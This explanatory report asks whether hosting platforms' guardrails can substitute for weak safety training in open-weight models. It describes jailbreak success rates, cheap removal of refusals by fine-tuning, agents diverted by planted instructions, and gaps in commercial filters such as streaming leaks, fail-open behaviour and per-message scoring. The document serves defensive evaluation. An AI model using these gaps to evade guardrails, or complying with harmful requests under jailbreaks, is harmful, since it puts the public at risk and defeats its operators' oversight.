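# Can hosting-platform guardrails replace missing safety training in open AI models?

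## Open models, hosting platforms and two kinds of safeguard

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model answers. Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, but many capable open-weight models have had little of it, or have safety training that fails when users try to get around it. Many people use these models without downloading them, through a host, which is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. A host can add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block a request or a response. If guardrails worked well enough, it would matter much less how the developer had trained the model.

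Hosting-platform guardrails can partly replace missing safety training. On the host's own service, a guardrail can stop many openly harmful requests, however the model would have answered them. But it has no effect on copies of the model running elsewhere, it is poor at detecting harm that no single exchange reveals, and stricter settings block more legitimate work. A host can therefore reduce the risk from a model with weak safety training, perhaps by a lot, but can't make it equivalent to a well-trained one.

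### From developer to user

The developer trains the model and publishes the weights, usually on a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face. A host loads the weights onto its servers and offers access through an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and get text back. An application builder, either a business or an individual, builds a product on the hosted model, and the user sees only that product. One company can fill several of these roles. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, sells access to them from its own servers, and other hosts sell access to the same models.

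OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives application builders access to many models and hosts. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall’s *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

Anyone can also run an open model without a hosting platform. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* lists individual developers, private companies and hospitals among those who can download such models and fine-tune them (train them further on their own data). The US telecommunications agency NTIA counts it among the benefits of open weights that people can use a model without sharing data with a third party. But self-hosting also puts the model beyond any host's guardrails. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers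 warn* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-model deployments over 293 days and warned that criminals could hijack machines running these models outside the major platforms' controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a small company sells a study assistant for chemistry students, built on an open-weight model that it rents from a host. When a student types a question, the application adds its own standing instructions and sends both to the host.

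The host first checks the input, often with a guard model, which is a classifier (frequently a small language model) that labels text or images as safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the host can return a standard refusal without passing the question to the main model. Otherwise the main model responds, and its safety training, if it has any, may lead it to refuse. An output check then examines the answer, preferably together with the question, because a list of quantities and temperatures could be a recipe for soap or for something dangerous. If the answer passes, the host sends it to the application, which shows it to the student.

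A host may run both an input check and an output check, one of them or neither. With both running, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the input check, the model and the output check all fail to stop it. If the model has no safety training, only the two checks are left to stop harmful answers. The three safeguards can also fail together, because a harmful request that appears harmless may get past both the input check and the model's safety training for the same reason.

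### What travels with the weights

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and at that stage it may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safer answer, and adjust the weights until the model produces similar replies. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The refusal is a tendency in the same weights that do everything else, not a rule in separate code, so further training can weaken or remove it. The UK's AI Security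 Institute (UK AISI) warns that people can remove such safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

Although safety training is fragile, it is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model and runs it unaltered still gets the refusals. A guardrail stays on the host's servers, where the user cannot edit it and the host can change it in a day. OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, receives its written policies each time it runs, so a host can change what it should flag by editing a document. To make the model itself refuse something new, a developer has to retrain it and publish new weights, and the old ones stay in circulation.

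Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, had both kinds of safeguard. The company described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also delayed the public release for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The weights are now public, but only the training is built into them, so anyone else who serves the model has to rebuild the screening and monitoring. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about the earlier GLM-5.2. Z.ai can guard its own service, but that protection is lost when others run the weights on their own hardware.

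### Model-level and system-level safeguards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's testing centre for AI models, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are part of the model, from system-level safeguards, such as classifiers for particular domains, which the operator of a service adds around it. Safety training is the main model-level safeguard, and a host's guardrails are system-level. Mazeika and colleagues had made the same distinction two years earlier, but they count the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as a model-level defence, although it stays with whoever runs the service. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in an announcement from the US National Security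 Agency, NSA (2026), but the evaluations discussed here use the older name.

The distinction matters because the best-known comparisons between American and Chinese models test some models with both kinds of safeguard and others without system-level ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus as the public gets them, with both kinds of safeguard active. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and it added no system-level safeguards to that model or to two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API, or any outside host of their models, and it cautions that results there might differ, especially for safeguards.

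| Configuration | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards | Did CAISI report responses to harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US models as the public gets them | Active | Active | Yes |
| US models with outer safeguards off | Active | Off | No, capability scores only |
| Chinese open-weight models without a host's guardrails | Active | None | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight models through a host | Active | Depends on the host | No |

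The published gap is between the first row and the third. Comparing the second row with the third would show how much the models' own training differs, and comparing the first with the fourth would show how two hosted services differ for their customers. CAISI ran some American models with the outer safeguards off, but only to measure their capabilities.

Suppose an American service gives harmful answers to 8 of 100 harmful requests. The model may have refused the other 92 by itself, or it may have been willing to answer 40, with a guardrail classifier catching 32 of them. The service is equally safe either way, but the model's safety training is far weaker in the second case. An observer would wrongly credit that training with stopping the 32 answers that the classifier caught.

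CAISI had good reason to test this configuration, because it matches what a person gets by self-hosting, which someone with bad intentions is free to do. It is the right test of what a freely available model will do in anyone's hands, and even a lenient one, because CAISI left the models' own refusals in place. But it is a poor guide to how safe the same model is behind a competent host's guardrails.

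The same caution applies to an earlier, often-quoted figure. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (an input written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse), compared with 8% for the US reference models. The announcement does not specify which safeguards were active. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the tests as using locally run weights instead of vendors' APIs, but this can be true only of DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. Some of the 86-point difference may therefore come from filters on the American services, though the published figures do not show how much.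 A gap that wide probably also reflects a real difference in training.

### How testers measure harmful compliance

All these percentages come from the same procedure. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests and have a judge label each answer. The share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer is called the harmful compliance rate, or the attack success rate when the testers use a jailbreak or another attack.

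HarmBench, a test set that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a common choice. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, including cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright violation. The researchers wrote them by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies, and tried to make much of the set ask for more than a search engine supplies. In a small check, one of them searched Google for sample behaviours and found about half of those from two older test sets, but none of those from the HarmBench category that ties each request to a specific context.

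For a given behaviour *y* and *N* test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the score is

rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to a prompt and *c* is the judge's verdict, 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Since thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, the judge is usually another model. For most of HarmBench it is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers trained on the task, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) puts its agreement with human judgement at a level comparable to GPT-4's.

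Judges also make errors. Mazeika and colleagues tested earlier judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, and found many of them unreliable. With the cruder scoring of older work, the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model could generate changed the attack success rate by up to 30%. Figures from two papers with different judges and settings are therefore hard to compare, even when the model is the same.

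The judge also scores a model's willingness to comply, not its competence. Under HarmBench's rules, a malicious program full of bugs counts as a successful attack, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. CAISI measures both full compliance and how much relevant detail an answer contains. Its cyber test has 30 requests, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and uses the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Measuring detail was useful for GLM-5.2, because jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, though, a single changed verdict moves the compliance rate by more than three percentage points.

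### What fixed test sets leave out

The makers of these sets remove ambiguous requests. Mazeika and colleagues filtered out behaviours that many people would want for good reasons, and CAISI stated the bad purpose in each of its cyber requests. This makes the scoring cleaner but the task easier for any safeguard, since people who mean harm don't have to state their purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's overt cyber requests but none of its ten agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over as many as 300 messages to develop a working exploit for a known flaw.

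Testing with a list of single prompts also provides little evidence about conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open-weight models from the technology company Cisco, compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns, and recommends guardrails that take account of context. Cisco sells security products, which is a reason to read the recommendation with some care, but single-prompt tests do leave out attacks that develop over several turns.

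An adaptive attack changes in response to what the defence blocks, unlike a fixed list of attacks. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one method, but no method worked on every model. A low attack success rate on a handful of known jailbreaks may therefore mean only that the test left out one that would have worked.

A set of only harmful requests also cannot reveal over-blocking, which is the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests. A guardrail that blocked every message would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but make the service unusable.

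## What weak safety training means and how it is measured

A model may have weak safety training for one of three reasons. Its developer may have done little or none. The developer may have trained it to refuse plain harmful requests, but those refusals fail when someone uses a jailbreak. Or the training may have worked until someone removed it from a downloaded copy. All three can produce the same harmful answer, so the percentage of harmful answers in a test often does not show which one applies.

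If safety training is missing, the host's guardrail has to catch every harmful request, including undisguised ones. If the training is brittle, the model refuses undisguised requests itself, and the guardrail mainly has to catch jailbreaks. Models whose safety training has been removed are mostly a problem outside the host's service, unless the host agrees to run them.

### Missing training

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 alongside R1, its better-known reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek made R1-Zero by giving reasoning problems to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarding answers for being correct and in the right format. It did no further training. This process did not reward refusals, so any tendency to refuse would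 have to come from the text that the base model had learned from.

R1 itself had some safety training, though apparently not much. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which showed step-by-step reasoning. It finished with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness as well as reasoning and helpfulness.

Marjanović and colleagues sent R1 and three other open-weight models 200 plain requests from HarmBench and used Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, to label the answers. R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the requests. The rate was 18% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base as R1 but without the reasoning training. It was 13.5% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

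Half of the gap between the two DeepSeek models comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The percentages imply 28 requests in that category, of which R1 answered 13 harmfully and V3 answered one. Both models gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harassment requests and to at least half of the misinformation requests. Llama Guard labelled the answers, so all these figures leave out harmful answers it failed to recognise. A host that checked R1's answers with the same classifier, set up the same way, would have blocked every harmful answer counted here but let through those Llama Guard missed.

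A smaller relative of R1, with 7 billion parameters, performed similarly in another test. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that it gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the harmful requests in a test set called OR-Bench, while refusing only 0.26% of the harmless ones. A low refusal rate on harmless requests does not by itself indicate little safety training, however. Across the 21 open-weight models in the audit, how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no relation to how often it answered harmful ones (correlation −0.032). Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and still giving harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

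Al Hasan and Biswas also found that rates varied less within model families than between them, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than a model's size. Their two judge models gave similar results for refusals of harmless requests but quite different results for harmful compliance, so the decimal places in harmful compliance rates mean little.

### Brittle training

Marjanović and colleagues then had R1 write jailbreaks and tried them on all four models. Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% on plain requests to 73% with the jailbreaks, slightly above R1's 72.5%. On plain requests, R1's rate had been sixty times Gemma's. V3 had the lowest rate with the jailbreaks, 66%, although its rate on plain requests was the second highest.

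DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model, is a more extreme case. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Their requests concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every plain request, but three different jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and no advanced knowledge of machine learning. The quickest attack reused a text that had circulated on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

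These tests ran through DeepSeek's own API, so if the company had guardrails on that service, they did not stop the attacks either. A fixed text that people reuse word for word should be among the easier things for a host to recognise and block. Two of the three attacks also needed control over more than the user's message, which a host can restrict on its own service but nobody can restrict on a downloaded copy.

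The pattern has continued in models released since August 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Sixteen days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, and with as many as 99.4% when they added the same short text to each request. Moonshot said at the announcement that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This protection differs from refusal because, if it works, a jailbroken model may be willing to help with a cyberattack but less good at it. A harmful compliance rate would not measure that reduction in ability.

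| Model | Tested by | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Marjanović and colleagues | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Marjanović and colleagues | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Marjanović and colleagues | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Marjanović and colleagues | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues | 0% | 98–100% |
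| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine | 0.3% | up to 99.4% |

The three studies used different requests, attacks and judges, so the table is more useful for comparing the two figures in each row than for ranking models across studies.

The best-known results for DeepSeek's earlier models measure only how often they gave harmful answers under attack. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench. They got a harmful answer to all 50, for less than $50. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. Other American models may have been closer to R1, since a reader commenting on Cisco's article pointed out that its chart showed Llama and GPT-4o doing little better. Fifty requests is a small sample, but even a cautious statistical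 estimate puts R1's true rate under that attack at about 94% or higher.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety mechanisms. Its experiment could not establish that, because a model with no safety training and a model whose training fails against a good jailbreak would both score 100%. When Marjanović and colleagues made plain requests, without a jailbreak, R1 gave no harmful answer to 70% of them, so it had probably learned to refuse some things, though far fewer than Gemma had.

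The 94% and 8% that NIST reported in 2025 are also rates under a common jailbreak. The 94% is for R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated, so the other two presumably did no better. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The 8% is equally important evidence that a common jailbreak can fail against a commercial service, though guardrails may be part of the reason. Later in 2025, Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* tested eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them.

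### Removed training

In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish took Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on a single graphics card for less than $200. Its refusal rate fell to about 1%. A model's size offers limited protection. By July 2026 Vadym Hadetskyi, Dario Pasquini and Artem Sorokin had reported experiments on removing refusals from Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

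A copy altered in this way can comply with harmful requests about as readily as a model that never had safety training, however well the original was trained to refuse them. Tests of the original are therefore a poor guide to how the copy will behave. For this reason, CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals accidentally. A host that lets application builders upload their own fine-tuned versions may therefore serve a model with weaker refusals than the one the developer published.

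### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Developers can train their models on the questions in public tests, so a high score may mean that a model is reliably safe or only that it has learned the test. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) tries to distinguish between these cases. Ubicloud, a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, commissioned the study from Superagent, an AI security firm.

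Superagent compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models in two rounds. The first used published benchmarks, including HarmBench. In the second, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 invented attacks, tried them, and changed its approach when one failed. Each overall score is an average of five parts, and the best possible score is 100. Two parts measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The other three measure whether it resists instructions hidden in documents, keeps secrets, and stays faithful to source material.

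| Model | Fixed tests, overall score | Adaptive tests, overall score | Successful adaptive attacks on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 2 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 11 of 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 93.55 | 50.2 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 18 of 24 |

Kimi K2.6 was about one point behind Claude on the fixed tests and 32 points behind on the adaptive ones. The last column adds up the attempts in the two parts that directly relate to safety training, and the gap remains.

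The samples are very small, however. Each part has about a dozen attempts, so one more success moves its score by about 8 points, and the difference between 11 successes and 10 is too small to rank Kimi and Nemotron. The agent also chose its attempts to suit each target, so they are not a random sample, and another run would produce different ones. Superagent asks readers to treat the adaptive scores as a sign of direction and rough size. Scoring was also stricter in the adaptive round, where an attack counted as successful even if the harmful content appeared only in the model's written-out reasoning, so some of the drop comes from the scoring change and not from better attacks.

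The study recommends guardrails built for each model, which could benefit both companies, since one is a security firm and the other is a host that could offer them. It also attributes most of Claude's lead to the guardrails on Anthropic's API, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation and that the tests did not measure it. The explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the study's rules, which do not count a block by the provider in a model's favour. If Superagent applied that rule successfully, much of Claude's lead must come from the model itself, or from filters that the testers could not recognise as filters.

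Superagent and FAR.AI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to the stored jailbreaks in Superagent's fixed tests, but the three jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues had used two months earlier, through the same company's API, worked almost every time. The stored jailbreaks come from a public collection that developers have had plenty of opportunity to train against, so resisting them is weak evidence that a model would resist others.

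### Strong in one domain, weak in another

The results of the two studies of DeepSeek V4 Pro also differ on plain requests. FAR.AI's researchers found that the model refused all of them, while Ubicloud reports a refusal score of 70.5% on 400 HarmBench requests. This is probably because FAR.AI asked about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, whereas HarmBench also covers subjects such as harassment, misinformation and copyright, on which DeepSeek may have trained the model less. The small R1 model in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas varied even more between benchmarks. It gave harmful answers to nearly 30% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, but on ToxiGen, a set of hateful prompts about demographic groups, its highest rate for any group was 0.59%.

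GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests from CAISI, even under public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI calls the model moderately robust against jailbreaks in both domains. It also resisted all 31 public attacks meant to hijack it while it worked as an agent. It withstood more rounds of adaptive hijacking attempts than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

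DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. V4-Pro was trained to refuse requests on the dangerous subjects that FAR.AI tested, but its refusals gave way under pressure. GLM-5.2's refusals were fairly firm, but it answered many biology questions that the American services refused. Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American services may come from those services' classifiers, which were active in the tests. The biology test also scored willingness and detail without checking whether the answers were correct.

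GLM-5.2 did far worse in a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, The Next Web reported, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. This result is compatible with CAISI's findings if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a harmful purpose, which would also explain why it refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks. A joint British and American evaluation published by NIST found that Kimi K3's safeguards also allow such work.

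A single safety score averages out this unevenness. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that deals with the problem by covering only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, gives refusal more weight, and includes one evaluation of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety classifiers and reaches closed models through their developers' services, so its ranking compares open models on their own with closed models that have their developers' safeguards.

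Some developers now test much more widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a new family of open-source models, describes 88 safety tasks in English with 16,458 scored answers for each model. It adds 311 tasks in which a model works with a browser, code, files or other tools. Some of these tasks are harmless, so the test also measures usefulness. With that many answers, a difference of two percentage points between models is unlikely to be chance, unlike in a test with 30 requests. But a single average could still hide a weakness as specific as GLM-5.2's in biology.

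### Robustness as a cost

A success rate is also less informative when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading closed models. The testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, so keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model hard to misuse.

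By comparison, the quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes and used a text from social media. However, the figures for the closed models presumably describe whole services, so part of the $14,000 is probably the cost of getting past the filters. The estimate does not separate that from the cost of defeating the model's own training.

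## How platform guardrails work and how much they detect

A guardrail scores some of the text that passes between a user and a model against a written list of harms, and blocks it if the score is high enough. The host or its customer chooses which text to check, which harms to list, and what score triggers a block, and those choices largely determine what gets through. The guard model's accuracy also matters, but it is hard to measure. In one test, Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91% of public test prompts correctly but only 34% of new ones.

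### What a guardrail checks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by when they act and how much text they consider at once. A guardrail can act before, while or after the model writes an answer. It can check single tokens, one prompt or response, or a whole session. Commercial hosts mostly check individual prompts before the model answers and individual responses afterward.

Guardrails on Microsoft Foundry, a platform where businesses rent and deploy AI models, can scan content at four points. Microsoft lists these as the user's input, the final output and, for agents only, what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The two tool checks are still in preview, and an agent whose guardrail omits them can send harmful content to a tool unscanned. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the harm filters on input score only the latest user message, without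 rescoring earlier ones. This makes a harmful request spread over several messages harder to catch.

On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers can choose which parts of a prompt the guardrail checks. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to tag the part to be checked so that the guardrail ignores the standing instructions, search results and conversation history. Bedrock's guardrails also don't check a reasoning model's intermediate steps, so an application that displays those steps shows its users unchecked text.

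### From a score to a block

Microsoft's filters use a classifier to rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). They block anything at or above a threshold, which is medium by default for text. Under the definitions Microsoft published in 2025, a message from someone who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice is low severity, so it passes. Instructions for a violent act against a person or infrastructure are medium or higher, so the filter should block them. But the medium level for violence also includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it, so the default filter could also block a history teacher's messages.

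AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that scores confidence rather than severity. It rates the confidence that a text belongs in each category as none, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses a filter strength. A low-strength filter blocks only high-confidence matches, while a high-strength filter blocks even low-confidence ones. A veiled but serious threat could therefore rate as severe on Microsoft's scale and still pass a low-strength Bedrock filter because its confidence score is too low.

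"High" means opposite things on the two platforms. High strength on Bedrock is the strictest setting, while a high threshold on Foundry is the most lenient, because it lets low- and medium-severity content through. Microsoft confuses the two meanings in its own documentation. The overview describes the high threshold as the "most restrictive" in the same row that says it flags only the most severe content. In the configuration guide, Microsoft advises customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which, taken literally, would give them the weakest filter available.

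Detection doesn't always lead to a block. On Foundry, a customer can set a control to annotate, which attaches a warning to the result that the application can act on or ignore. If the control blocks a prompt, the application gets an error message. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply then carries an error note, which helps only if the application builder has written code to look for it.

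### Finished and streamed answers

An output check is simplest when the answer is complete, because the guard model can score all of it before the user sees any. But most chat products stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. A host can handle streaming in one of two ways.

By default, Foundry and Bedrock both hold back each chunk of text, check it and then release it. The user waits slightly longer and sees the answer arrive in blocks. If a chunk fails the check, the user has already received the earlier ones, but each of those passed the check.

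The alternative is to send the text immediately and check it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes, after which the guardrail blocks the rest. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 150 to 200 words, which is enough for a short list of instructions. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants. It recommends that applications remove the text from the screen when the signal arrives, but by then a user may have read it or a program may have saved it.

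These choices are mostly about speed. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, and advises busy services to start with only the essential controls.

### Account monitoring and bans

Filters check one exchange at a time, but a host can also look for patterns across an account. In 2025, Microsoft described how it does this for the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers label prompts and responses, and a second system scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to frequent or severe harmful content and to repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model reviews samples of the flagged material, and authorised employees may look at unclear cases. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension or termination.

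This layer can catch someone who fails 50 times and succeeds on the 51st, which a filter that checks each attempt separately cannot do. But it detects misuse only after it has happened, and the host's customer is often a business with thousands of users, who would all lose access if the host suspended that business. Customers with sensitive data can also apply to have human review removed, and Microsoft acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft's privacy documentation describes similar analysis for all the models Microsoft sells directly.

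AWS monitors some models more closely than others. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from that rule, and the document lists no retention rule for any other open-weight model. AWS may still use automated abuse detection on open-weight models and suspend customers who break its terms. But the stored traffic, which would make a pattern of misuse easiest to reconstruct, comes from closed models by two American developers.

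### What hosts switch on by default

Microsoft has the most protective defaults of the four companies compared below. Its default configuration for text models applies all four harm filters to prompts and responses. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and responses for copyrighted text and code. However, for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 vision models, the filters check text but not images. Microsoft trained and tested the four text classifiers in eight languages and says quality may vary in others.

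Customers can adjust this default protection by raising or lowering the severity thresholds, and a program can substitute a different guardrail for a single request. When a customer gives an agent its own guardrail, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model, even if the agent's is weaker. On the current platform, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off a harm filter. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes looser rules for models deployed through the older portal's serverless option. Customers there can disable filtering with a switch, and filtering does not run if they call the model through an API other than the standard one. Microsoft also lets an organisation impose minimum controls on all of its own deployments.

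On Bedrock, the customer builds the guardrail and attaches it to requests. AWS requires at least one filter (*Create your guardrail*), but the customer chooses which, so a guardrail that blocks only swear words and competitors' names would qualify. For a model with weak safety training, the most useful option is probably the denied-topics filter, which blocks subjects the customer describes in ordinary language.

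Two business-software companies that offer access to models also let the customer decide whether to use guardrails. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a feature that was still in beta in May 2026. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* calls its guardrails "built-in", but they run only when the calling program sets a field to true. Specialist hosts that compete by offering cheap access to open-weight models may do more or less than any of these companies.

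| Host | On by default | Optional | No category of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; jailbreaks; copyright | Personal data, attacks hidden in documents, tool checks | Cyberattacks, dual-use biology and chemistry, fraud, misinformation |
| Amazon Bedrock | Detection of child sexual abuse images | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks; denied topics; word lists; personal data | Cyberattacks, dual-use biology and chemistry, unless the customer defines them |
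| Databricks | No model-based guardrail until the customer sets one up | Safety, privacy and compliance checks | Depends on the customer's policies |
| Infor | None until the caller sets the field | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Jailbreaks, cyberattacks, dual-use biology and chemistry |

The gaps in the last column match known weaknesses of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1's on chemical and biological weapons and GLM-5.2's on biology and exploit development. The standard filters come from content moderation, which mainly targets abusive, sexual or violent text. A request for a chemical weapon might count as violence, since Microsoft's definition mentions weapons and terrorism, and "misconduct" on Bedrock presumably covers some hacking and fraud. But a violence classifier may not flag a calmly worded question about a pathogen or a software flaw.

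Microsoft's jailbreak filter is better suited to models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refuse plain requests but comply when a well-known jailbreak is used. If the filter recognises the jailbreak, the topic of the underlying request doesn't matter.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Hosts that build their own guardrails usually start from an open guard model, which will have one of two designs.

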